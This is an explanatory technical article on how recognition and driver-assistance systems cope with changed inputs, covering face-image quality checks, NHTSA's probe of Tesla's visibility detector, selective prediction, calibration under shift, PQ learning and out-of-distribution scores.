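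The best-known free tool for these checks is Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security developed and the European Union agency eu-LISA maintains. According to eu-LISA's *OFIQ Frequently Asked Questions*, it is the reference implementation of ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5*, an international standard that defines how to calculate each quality measure. The standard's measures include even lighting, sharpness and coverings, along with a single overall score. *Face Image Quality* (Busch, 2026) notes that the developers chose OFIQ's algorithms partly for their accuracy in NIST's tests.

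Even so, OFIQ's overall score did poorly when researchers at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its Maryland test facility tried it with 16 commercial recognition systems, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. The systems accurately matched many faces that OFIQ had rated as very poor, and filtering out low scores did not substantially reduce errors. Retaking a photograph sometimes took extra time without improving the quality much. The researchers thought the tool could still help choose the best of several photographs of the same person.

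A likely reason is that the standard describes an ideal passport portrait, while current recognition software tolerates many departures from one. A slightly open mouth, for example, breaks the passport rules but may not affect the match. However, the DHS result concerns one overall score, and a separate measurement of how much of the face is covered could still be useful for finding masks. An operator can test this by running the gate's own recognition software on pairs of test photographs, grouping them by covered area, and calculating the FNMR of each group. The operator can then set the limit at the covered area where the FNMR starts to exceed their tolerance.

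### How much harm bad light does depends on the camera

NIST's two sets of test photographs are webcam pictures from border entry and kiosk photographs, which are the harder set. Yang reports that when quality software discarded the same small share of images from each set, more recognition errors generally remained among the kiosk photographs. Light varied in the kiosk photographs, but so did poses and backgrounds, and NIST compared them with webcam pictures instead of good visa portraits, so the result does not isolate the effect of light.

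Sirotin (2021) describes a more informative experiment, which used one matching system with 11 camera systems. Two photographs of the same person generally received a higher similarity score when the person's face appeared lighter in the image. The size of the increase depended on the camera system. The limits for a brightness check at one gate may therefore be wrong for another gate with different cameras.

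### Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility

A moving car cannot stop to retake a poor image. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a human supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added what regulators call a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver.

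Much of what the public knows about its performance comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the case that October, citing four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. At first, the agency asked broadly whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility.

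By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and had focused on the detector. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In those crashes, the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react, and FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

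The detector and the driving software can fail together because they depend on the same cameras. If glare hides a car and the detector misses the glare, nothing else in the system will show that the road isn't empty. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, could reveal the problem. If radar detects an object 60 metres ahead where the cameras show none, that is evidence that one of them is wrong, even if nobody has written a check for that kind of glare.

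Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report to NHTSA on a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

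The nine crashes show that the detector can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often it fails. NHTSA started from crash reports, so its sample leaves out every occasion when an alert came in time and nothing happened. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its own data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

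On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

### What the regulator asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, several of which would be useful to anyone judging a detector of this kind. For two versions of the detector, the agency asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where it correctly raised no alarm, along with the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust. It asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the driver being alerted and FSD disengaging. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

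NHTSA also asked whether changes that Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real cases. Drivers meet glare on almost every sunny morning, so a sensitive detector would interrupt them often, and its developer would have good reason to raise the threshold for an alert.

In 2024 Tesla also changed the alert itself, switching the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removing its chime. The letter includes a request for Tesla's reasons. A driver looking away from the screen may not notice a silent yellow message, even if the detector that triggers it is accurate.

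NHTSA also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests a case for keeping radar, but the contents are not public.

Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. In April 2025 the company said that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates its cameras' loss of performance in glare. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has defended the removal of radar on safety grounds. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, he conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed and that the available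 radar made the combined system less safe. Electrek disputes this and points out that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

Tesla had until 12 August to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the individual crashes, the false alarms and the radar document. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. No report of either outcome had appeared by early December 2026.

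### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and the alert comes when it is 30 metres from a stationary vehicle, one second before it would hit it. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 64 metres to stop. Even if the driver braked at the instant of the alert, the car would hit the vehicle at about 22 metres a second.

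Real drivers take time to react. If v is the speed, t the time the driver needs to start braking and a the deceleration, the alert has to come at a distance of at least

d = v · t + v² / (2a).

A driver who reacts in two seconds needs 124 metres, or about four seconds of warning. A driver who has to look up from a phone and takes five seconds to react needs 214 metres, or about seven seconds. Both reaction times are assumptions. The distances are shorter if the vehicle ahead is moving in the same direction.

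In a letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its research on drivers' reaction times. It also quoted Musk's reply on X to a user who had asked about texting while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

Fog makes the problem harder because the cameras may not be able to see an obstacle at the distance where the alert has to come. If they can see only 80 metres, a system that waits for an obstacle can't give the driver 124 metres of warning. Either the detector has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle appears, or the car has to slow down. At that visibility, with a driver who reacts in two seconds, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 22 metres a second, or 80 km/h.

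### Problems that nobody listed

A list of checks can cover only the problems that someone anticipated. In 2019, a gate that checked only head position, focus and brightness would have let most masked faces through, since a masked traveller can face forward in good light and perfect focus. Broad measurements help, since a check for how much of the face is covered will respond to a scarf or a hand as well as a mask. However, it will not respond to a change in how the camera processes colour.

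Such a list could easily miss a software upgrade to medical imaging equipment. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (De Vries et al., 2023) describes a test of a commercial AI system on past X-ray images from a regional screening programme in the United Kingdom. After an upgrade to the X-ray equipment's software, the share of women whom the AI would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate decision threshold for each version of the equipment's software.

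An upgrade like this may leave no blur, glare or covering for a check to find. A hospital can add the equipment's software version to its checks, but only after someone discovers that the version matters.

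## Letting the model decline cases it may get wrong

A hospital that doesn't check its X-ray equipment's software version still has some protection if its AI gives low confidence scores to the images it misreads, because the hospital can send those images to a radiologist. This method, called selective prediction, needs only a score that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong, so nobody has to know in advance what could make an image difficult.

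A selective system combines a classifier h, which has an answer for every input x, with a confidence score g(x) and a threshold τ. It gives the answer h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise declines. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = P(g(x) ≥ τ),

selective risk = P(h(x) ≠ y, given that g(x) ≥ τ).

If a system answers 800 cases out of 1,000 and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%. Neither figure means much alone, since a system can avoid all errors by answering nothing.

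### When declining is cheaper than answering

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs d, which might be the price of an agent's time. Since even an ideal model is wrong about x with probability 1 − max p(y|x), this is also its average cost of answering. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − max p(y|x) ≤ d, or equivalently when

max p(y|x) ≥ 1 − d.

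If checking a passport by hand costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, the system should answer only when its best answer is at least 95% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the analysis of when declining is optimal.

The same reasoning applies at a boarding gate, where one kind of error is worse than the other. Let q be the probability that the two photographs show different people. If the loss is 100 for accepting an impostor, 1 for rejecting a genuine traveller and 0.1 for calling the agent, then the average loss is 100q for accepting and 1 − q for rejecting. The gate should accept when q is at most 0.1%, reject when q is at least 90%, and call the agent when q is in between.

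Chow's rule still holds under covariate shift. It depends only on p(y|x), which stays the same, so a system with the true probabilities could keep its threshold when people start wearing masks and would decline more often. (The cost d may rise, though, if a queue forms at the agent's desk.) Real systems have only estimates of those probabilities, learned from data with few masks.

### Common confidence scores

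The last layer of a classification network produces one number z for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The largest of these values is the most common confidence score, and it requires no extra computation. A related score is the entropy of all the values, which is low when one answer dominates. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found them almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.923 each.

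An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. If five networks give the answer "same person" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.55, the average is 0.80, so their disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Using five networks takes roughly five times the computation of using one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble but requires training only one network, which it runs many times with a random part switched off each time.

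Face recognition software usually returns a similarity score s instead of probabilities. An operator can use the margin |s − T|, the distance between that score and the decision threshold, as a confidence score. Suppose the operator sets T = 0.60 for the ten invented comparisons from the start and sends every comparison within 0.05 of the threshold to an agent. On bare faces, the gate declines three comparisons, including the two it would have got wrong, and gets the other seven right. With masks, it declines two and answers eight. It gets two of those eight wrong because the masks have pushed the scores of two genuine travellers so far below the threshold that the rejections look confident. Coverage rises from 70% to 80%, while selective risk rises from zero to 25%.

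Rounding can also spoil a confidence score. When a network is very confident, a computer may round many different softmax values to exactly 1, so those cases can no longer be ranked by confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a type of large image network. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit precision. An operator who finds thousands of cases with a confidence of exactly 1 should check the precision first.

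### Setting the threshold on held-out data

An operator usually begins with a target, such as at most 1% errors among the answered cases, and needs a threshold that meets it. Simply picking the lowest threshold that meets the target on a test set is risky, because the test set may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that allows for luck:

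1. Collect labelled cases that the model did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Pick a candidate threshold. Count the n cases that the system would answer and the k that it would get wrong.
3. Find the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely. It is the solution of Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, where j runs from 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is a small probability such as 0.1%.
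4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more cases. If it is above, try a higher one.

Each try halves the range of possible thresholds, so a search over 5,000 labelled cases takes only 13 tries. Dividing δ by the number of tries keeps the overall chance of a false guarantee below δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a CIFAR-10 network that made 6.5% errors when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, the selective version answered 78.6% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while answering almost 60% of images, though they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

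Small samples reduce coverage. If the system makes no errors on n answered cases, the equation in step 3 becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 cases. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once and divided δ among them, so guaranteeing at most 5% errors took 171 answered images even when every answer was correct. With 1,000 labelled images, the system met this target using the entropy score. It answered 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of its answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, a score based on distances inside the network could not meet the target at any threshold.

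Like any accuracy estimate, these guarantees do not extend to arbitrary distribution shift, as Gogulapati states. If a gate operator set a threshold with a 99.9% guarantee in January 2020, that guarantee no longer applied by May.

### Why good calibration does not survive a change in the mix

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9. Calibration is an average over all inputs with the same score, and that average can change even if no individual input does.

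Suppose a system gives many travellers a confidence of 0.95. It is right on 96% of those with bare faces and on 60% of those with masks (both figures are invented). When 2% of this group wear masks, the system is right on 95.3% of the group, and its calibration looks excellent. When 90% wear masks, it is right on 63.6%. Before the pandemic, too few people wore masks for a calibration test on the whole group to reveal the problem, but testing masked faces separately would have revealed it.

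The consequences of a sudden change in appearance depend on whether the confidence scores fall along with accuracy. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, with a confidence threshold that gives 1% selective risk, meaning that 1% of the cases it answers are wrong. Then the light changes across the whole site and the classifier's accuracy drops to 60%, so it would get 4,000 cases a day wrong if it answered them all.

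| | Before the shift | After, confidence falls too | After, confidence stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 9,000 | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| Errors among them | 90 | 80 | 3,230 |
| Coverage | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Selective risk | 1% | 2% | 38% |
| Cases declined | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |

If the model's confidence falls, the system makes about as few errors as before, but people have to handle six times as many cases. If its confidence stays high, declining cases achieves almost nothing. A system that answered 8,500 cases chosen at random would make 3,400 errors, only 170 more than this one.

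The dangerous outcome is also harder to notice, because an operator who tracks coverage would notice a drop from 90% to 40% within the hour but might dismiss a drop to 85% as an ordinary bad day.

### Why rescaling the confidence barely helps

A perfect confidence score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. A system with such a score and accuracy a at full coverage could answer a share a of all cases without error. Any further answers would be wrong, so its accuracy at a higher coverage c would be a/c. With a perfect score, the system above would make no errors on its 6,000 most confident cases after the shift, and 2,500 errors if it answered 8,500.

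Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the real one the selective classification gap. They prove that it is no larger than a sum of terms from five sources, shown here with examples from the gate:

| Source of the gap | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible uncertainty | The mask hides what would tell two people apart | A better photograph |
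| A model that is too simple | The network cannot learn fine detail around the eyes | A larger model |
| Bad ranking | Some wrong matches get higher confidence than right ones | An ensemble, or a model trained to predict errors |
| Small samples | The operator has only 200 labelled cases | More labelled cases |
| Imperfect training, and shift | Masks were rare in the training data | Training on masked faces |

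Many developers try to improve confidence scores by rescaling them after training. If a model is right on only 80% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.95, they can replace 0.95 with 0.80. This makes the scores more accurate, which matters if an operator wants to apply Chow's rule directly. But if the rescaling preserves the order of the scores, the system still answers the same cases and makes the same mistakes at any given coverage.

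The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides every z by the same constant before applying softmax. With two possible answers, such as "same person" and "different people", it cannot change the ranking, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two z values. With more answers, it can change the ranking slightly. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging can move a case up or down the ranking.

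Rescaling can still help when the scores rank cases well but are too high overall, because a fixed threshold then accepts too many cases. However, choosing the right correction requires labelled cases from after the shift, and an operator has few or none in the first days of a sudden change.

Raising the confidence threshold is the obvious emergency measure, but it also depends on how well confidence ranks the cases. Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if there are no "inversion zones", ranges of confidence in which the system is more accurate than it is above them. Masks could create such a zone, because some of the extra false matches between masked faces could have very high similarity scores. A stricter threshold would then discard good matches before these false ones.

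Doku tested the condition on film recommendations, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. When the test data came from a later period than the training data, raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three points, the same number as with random scores. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble or adding information about how recent the ratings were reduced the number of such points to one or two.

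### How confidence scores behave on shifted images

The first large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted pictures, but its calibration error increased significantly under strong distortion. Ensembles degraded least, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty. Larger single networks did not match them, so the advantage did not come only from having more parameters.

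Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several research fields, which had rarely been tested against one another. No score consistently beat the plain softmax score across realistic changes in the images. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as distances from the training data, did best when the new images showed entirely different kinds of object, but they usually did worse than softmax when only the appearance of the objects had changed.

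Softmax beat the alternatives but was still not safe to rely on. In one of the datasets, Camelyon17, the model has to find cancer in microscope images of tissue, and the shifted test images come from a different hospital. Jaeger and colleagues report selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. With the softmax score, this risk rose from 1.0% to 14.3% at the new hospital for a conventional network, and from 0.009% to 6.3% for a vision transformer. Adding Monte Carlo dropout to the transformer gave slightly better results on familiar data but raised the risk at the new hospital to 30.4%. An operator who chose between the two versions of the transformer using data from the original hospital would have picked the one that did worse at the new hospital.

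These averages rise partly because the classifier makes more mistakes and partly because the confidence score is worse at ranking them. Rabanser and Papernot separate the two effects by comparing each system with the best possible ranking at the same accuracy. On Camelyon17 and on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, the real curve fell further below the ideal one after the shift, so the ranking had worsened as well as the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew as the distortion got stronger.

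Newer and larger models have not removed the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances added. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, yet the networks still gave an answer for almost every image. Even an ideal model might be unable to identify the ground through heavy cloud, but it would give low confidence scores and decline to answer.

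Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could offset the damage in these tests, although Ovadia and colleagues had good results with ensembles. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. Networks pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident under cloud than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, even though the two groups were equally well calibrated on clear pictures.

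### A video test in which confidence barely moved

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) removed information instead of distorting it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that newer versions have since replaced, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with only six. It gave a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer.

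The median stated confidence was 0.9 in both conditions, and the mean fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz also calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the five answer letters, in case the stated number was just a habit of phrasing. That measure rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has.

The error rates support a milder conclusion. Removing two thirds of the frames raised the error rate on all answered questions only from 23.6% to 27.4%, probably because many questions need just one good frame. A two-thirds drop in confidence would have been hard to justify when accuracy fell by about four percentage points. At a fixed threshold of 0.71, coverage dropped from 63.7% to 53.7% and selective risk stayed at about 9%, close to the harmless outcome in the invented example above.

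A more worrying result came when the model saw frames from only the first half of each video. Its accuracy in the answer-letter test fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Confidence therefore fell about four points less than accuracy, a far smaller difference than in the satellite tests.

Text models can fail more completely. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) studied the marking of names in financial texts. On familiar material, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share containing an error from 34.3% to below 2%. On very different material, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence score could pick out a usefully large set of correct ones. With accuracy that low, even a perfect ranking would let a system answer only about one sentence in twenty without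 error, so it would have to decline nearly everything.

The results vary too much between models and kinds of shift to predict how a particular gate will behave, and none of these experiments involved face recognition. The operator can test the gate directly by keeping the threshold fixed, drawing masks on labelled photographs as NIST did, and comparing coverage and selective risk with and without the masks. Repeating this with darkened photographs would test a change in lighting. If coverage barely moves while selective risk rises sharply, the confidence score gives no protection against that change.

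### A guarantee that holds for any covariate shift

The threshold procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv uses only old data, so its guarantee does not cover new conditions. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed that unlabelled examples of the new inputs are enough for a guarantee, however much the inputs have changed. They call the approach PQ learning, after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q.

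The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to answer. With high probability, the result must satisfy

P(x is not in S, for old inputs) + P(x is in S and h(x) is wrong, for new inputs) ≤ ε.

The system must rarely decline cases like those it was trained on, and it must rarely give wrong answers on new cases. There can be no limit on how many new cases it declines, because if every new input is unlike anything in the training data, declining them all may be the only safe course.

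Their algorithm, Rejectron, works by looking for rival classifiers:

1. Train h on the labelled old data.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the old data but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

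This works because the true rule, which always gives the correct answer, agrees with h on the old data and is therefore one of the possible rivals. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs that it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would have found a rival. The algorithm never learns which classifier is the true rule. It finishes in at most 1/ε rounds because it declines more than a share ε of the new inputs in each round.

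For a gate where the share of masked travellers rises from 2% to 90%, the guarantee also limits how many inputs the system can decline. Masked faces have become 45 times as common and bare faces less common, so no kind of input is more than 45 times as frequent as before. If the system declines at most 1% of the old inputs, it can then decline at most 45% of the new ones. This assumes that the few masked travellers in the old data looked like the later ones. If the old data had contained no masks, the system could have declined every masked face without breaking the guarantee.

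### What PQ learning assumes and costs

The basic theorem assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, as in covariate shift, and that some classifier of the chosen type is right on every input, old and new. Masks make the second assumption less plausible, because a masked pair of photographs may be compatible with either answer. If the best available classifier has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee in every case that the rates of errors on new inputs and refusals on old ones both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

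The guarantee also counts errors as a share of all new cases rather than only the answered ones. If the system answers only 10% of cases, wrong answers can make up just 2% of all cases and still be a fifth of the answers it gives. An operator who has promised a certain selective risk (the error rate among answered cases) has to divide the guaranteed error rate by coverage (the share of cases answered).

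Then there is the amount of data. Let v be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is, and let n be the number of labelled old examples and also of unlabelled new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the system declines at most a share ε* of old inputs and gives wrong answers to at most 2ε* of new ones, where

ε* = √(8v · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

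For a classifier that adds up nine weighted measurements and compares the total with a cut-off, v is 10, and getting ε* down to 5% with 95% confidence takes about 440,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. Modern image networks are far more flexible, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for them at any realistic sample size. Some of this need for data is unavoidable because, for some types of classifier, the combined rate of refusals and errors provably cannot shrink faster than √(v/n). Halving that rate therefore takes four times as much data, compared with about twice as much for ordinary learning without a shift.

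The method can still work better in practice than its formula suggests. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters and then mixed in capitals. They used a simplified method that trains a second model to distinguish old inputs from new and declines those that look clearly new. It rejected mostly capitals and made few errors on the inputs it accepted. But SelectiveNet, an older method trained without the new inputs, also did well, with an error rate of 0.81%.

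The difference appeared in a harsher test, in which the researchers filled much of the new data with near-copies of letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet's error rate rose to 76.8%. Each copy looked like an ordinary letter. The only warning sign was the sudden increase in similar letters, which a system cannot detect if it judges one input at a time.

At a gate, the simplified method would decline masked travellers whom the software could identify correctly, because a model trained to distinguish 2019 photographs from 2020 ones would mostly learn to recognise masks. Full Rejectron declines an input only when a second classifier gives a different answer. An operator can approximate this, without the formal guarantee, by training several networks that agree on the old data and declining the cases on which they differ.

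The method also cannot protect the first masked travellers, because someone has to collect unlabelled new inputs before it can be used. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it can also be useful in retrospect, for example in a daily run that flags earlier decisions for inspection. They warn against using it as a substitute for representative training data, because a system that declines to judge some groups of people much more often than others can also do harm.

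Goel and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to systems that take a series of actions, such as a self-driving car. Their algorithm compares the car's planned actions with those of a small set of rival policies, all consistent with the training data, and stops at the first disagreement. The number of rivals it needs does not grow with the length of the journey. However, the developer needs recordings of the same expert driving in the new conditions. These can leave out the steering and braking commands, but they would not exist for the first blizzard.

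### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

A PQ learner decides case by case whether to make a prediction. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies the simpler decision of whether to use the classifier on the new data at all. The learner again receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and it either rejects the whole new set or accepts it and supplies a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier must have a low error rate on the new data. The learner must accept if the new inputs have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Both guarantees hold with high probability.

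One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of the measurements, their squares, products of pairs, and so on. If any average differs noticeably between old and new inputs, the method rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the old data and uses that as the classifier. When the averages match, a polynomial that fits the old data well is guaranteed to do well on the new data too.

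Giving up case-by-case decisions allows faster algorithms. Any method for PQ learning also solves this easier problem, but PQ learning is believed to be too slow to do exactly, even for some simple types of classifier. Klivans and colleagues obtain faster algorithms by making strong assumptions about the old data, for example that the measurements follow a bell curve or consist of independent coin flips. They assume nothing about the distribution of the new inputs, but photographs of faces satisfy neither assumption about the old data.

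Even with those assumptions, some problems remain impractical to solve. For classifiers whose positive cases form a convex region (one without dents or holes), the time needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Ordinary learning is much faster for the same classifiers, so the extra difficulty comes from having to certify performance on new data.

The guarantee that such a method will accept inputs also holds only when the training and test data have identical distributions, so it may reject the whole batch over a harmless change, such as people starting to wear winter coats.

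## Scoring how unlike the training data an input is

PQ learning and testable learning both start from a sample of the new inputs, which an operator does not have on the first day of a change. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs only familiar data. It gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, so in principle it could flag the very first masked traveller at a gate. The usual procedure is:

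1. Run the trained model on familiar images and record either its outputs z, one for each possible answer, or its features, the list of numbers that a network calculates just before the outputs.
2. Combine those numbers into one score.
3. Calculate the score for familiar images that the model did not train on, and set a cut-off that most of them pass.
4. Flag any later image whose score is beyond the cut-off.

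### Energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

The energy score uses the outputs. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as

energy = log Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where a high value means "familiar". The idea is that a familiar image usually produces at least one large output. Softmax confidence misses this because it depends only on the differences between outputs. Outputs of (8, 7, 6) and (2, 1, 0) both give a confidence of 0.67, but their energies are 8.4 and 2.4. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put a minus sign in front of the formula, so that a high value means "strange". An operator who confuses the two conventions will flag the wrong images.

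The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. Let a be the features of the new image, μ_c the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features vary in each direction. Then

D² = min over c of (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c).

This score is the distance from an input to the nearest class average, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction. A small difference therefore adds a lot to the score in a direction where familiar images hardly vary.

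The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a to the k-th closest training image. It requires no assumption about the shape of the training data, but the system has to store the features of many training images and search them for each new input.

The energy score needs a fixed list of possible answers, which software that compares two face templates may not have. The two distances can be computed from the templates, if the vendor lets the operator read them.

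An operator can set the cut-off by sorting 1,000 held-out photographs of bare faces by distance and choosing the value that 950 of them fall below. The gate will then flag about ten people on a flight of 200 bare-faced travellers. A looser cut-off flags fewer bare faces but misses more unusual images. This method uses no photographs of masked faces, so it doesn't show how many of them the gate will flag.

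### Two masked faces, one far away and one inside the cluster

Suppose a network reduces each face to two features. For bare faces, both features average 5, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 respectively, and they are uncorrelated. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of bare faces have a Mahalanobis distance below 2.45, so the operator uses that as the cut-off.

| Face | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Closest training face | Distance to it |
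|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | (9, 5) | 2.0 | (8.5, 5) | 0.5 |
| Masked, A | (6, 8) | 6.0 | (6, 5.5) | 2.5 |
| Masked, B | (7, 5.5) | 1.4 | (7, 5) | 0.5 |

For face A, the calculation is (6 − 5)²/2² + (8 − 5)²/0.5² = 36.25, and the square root is about 6.0. A is closer to the centre than the bare face is in straight-line distance, but bare faces hardly vary in the direction the mask moved A. A is unusual by both distances.

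Face B passes both tests, but its score of 1.4 doesn't prove that the match is correct. The network may have ignored the mask and recognised the traveller, or the mask may have moved the face's features close to those of other people. Face A's high score doesn't prove an error either, because the mask may have changed a feature that has little effect on the match.

### New categories, and familiar ones that look different

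Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for two situations that call for different responses. In the first, the input belongs to a new category. A classifier that has learned only cats and dogs can't label an aeroplane correctly, because it has no category for aeroplanes. In the second, the input belongs to a familiar category but looks different. The classifier can still label a dog in a raincoat correctly. Masks and dim light also change how an input looks without changing its category.

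Most benchmarks for OOD detection test whether a detector notices new categories. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states the convention that an image with a changed style, quality or lighting still counts as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. "Full-spectrum" benchmarks apply this convention by adding blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and other altered pictures to the in-distribution test images, so a detector scores lower if it flags them.

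A detector may therefore score well on such a benchmark because it ignores the changes that worry a gate operator. Before relying on a vendor's AUROC, the operator should ask which images counted as familiar.

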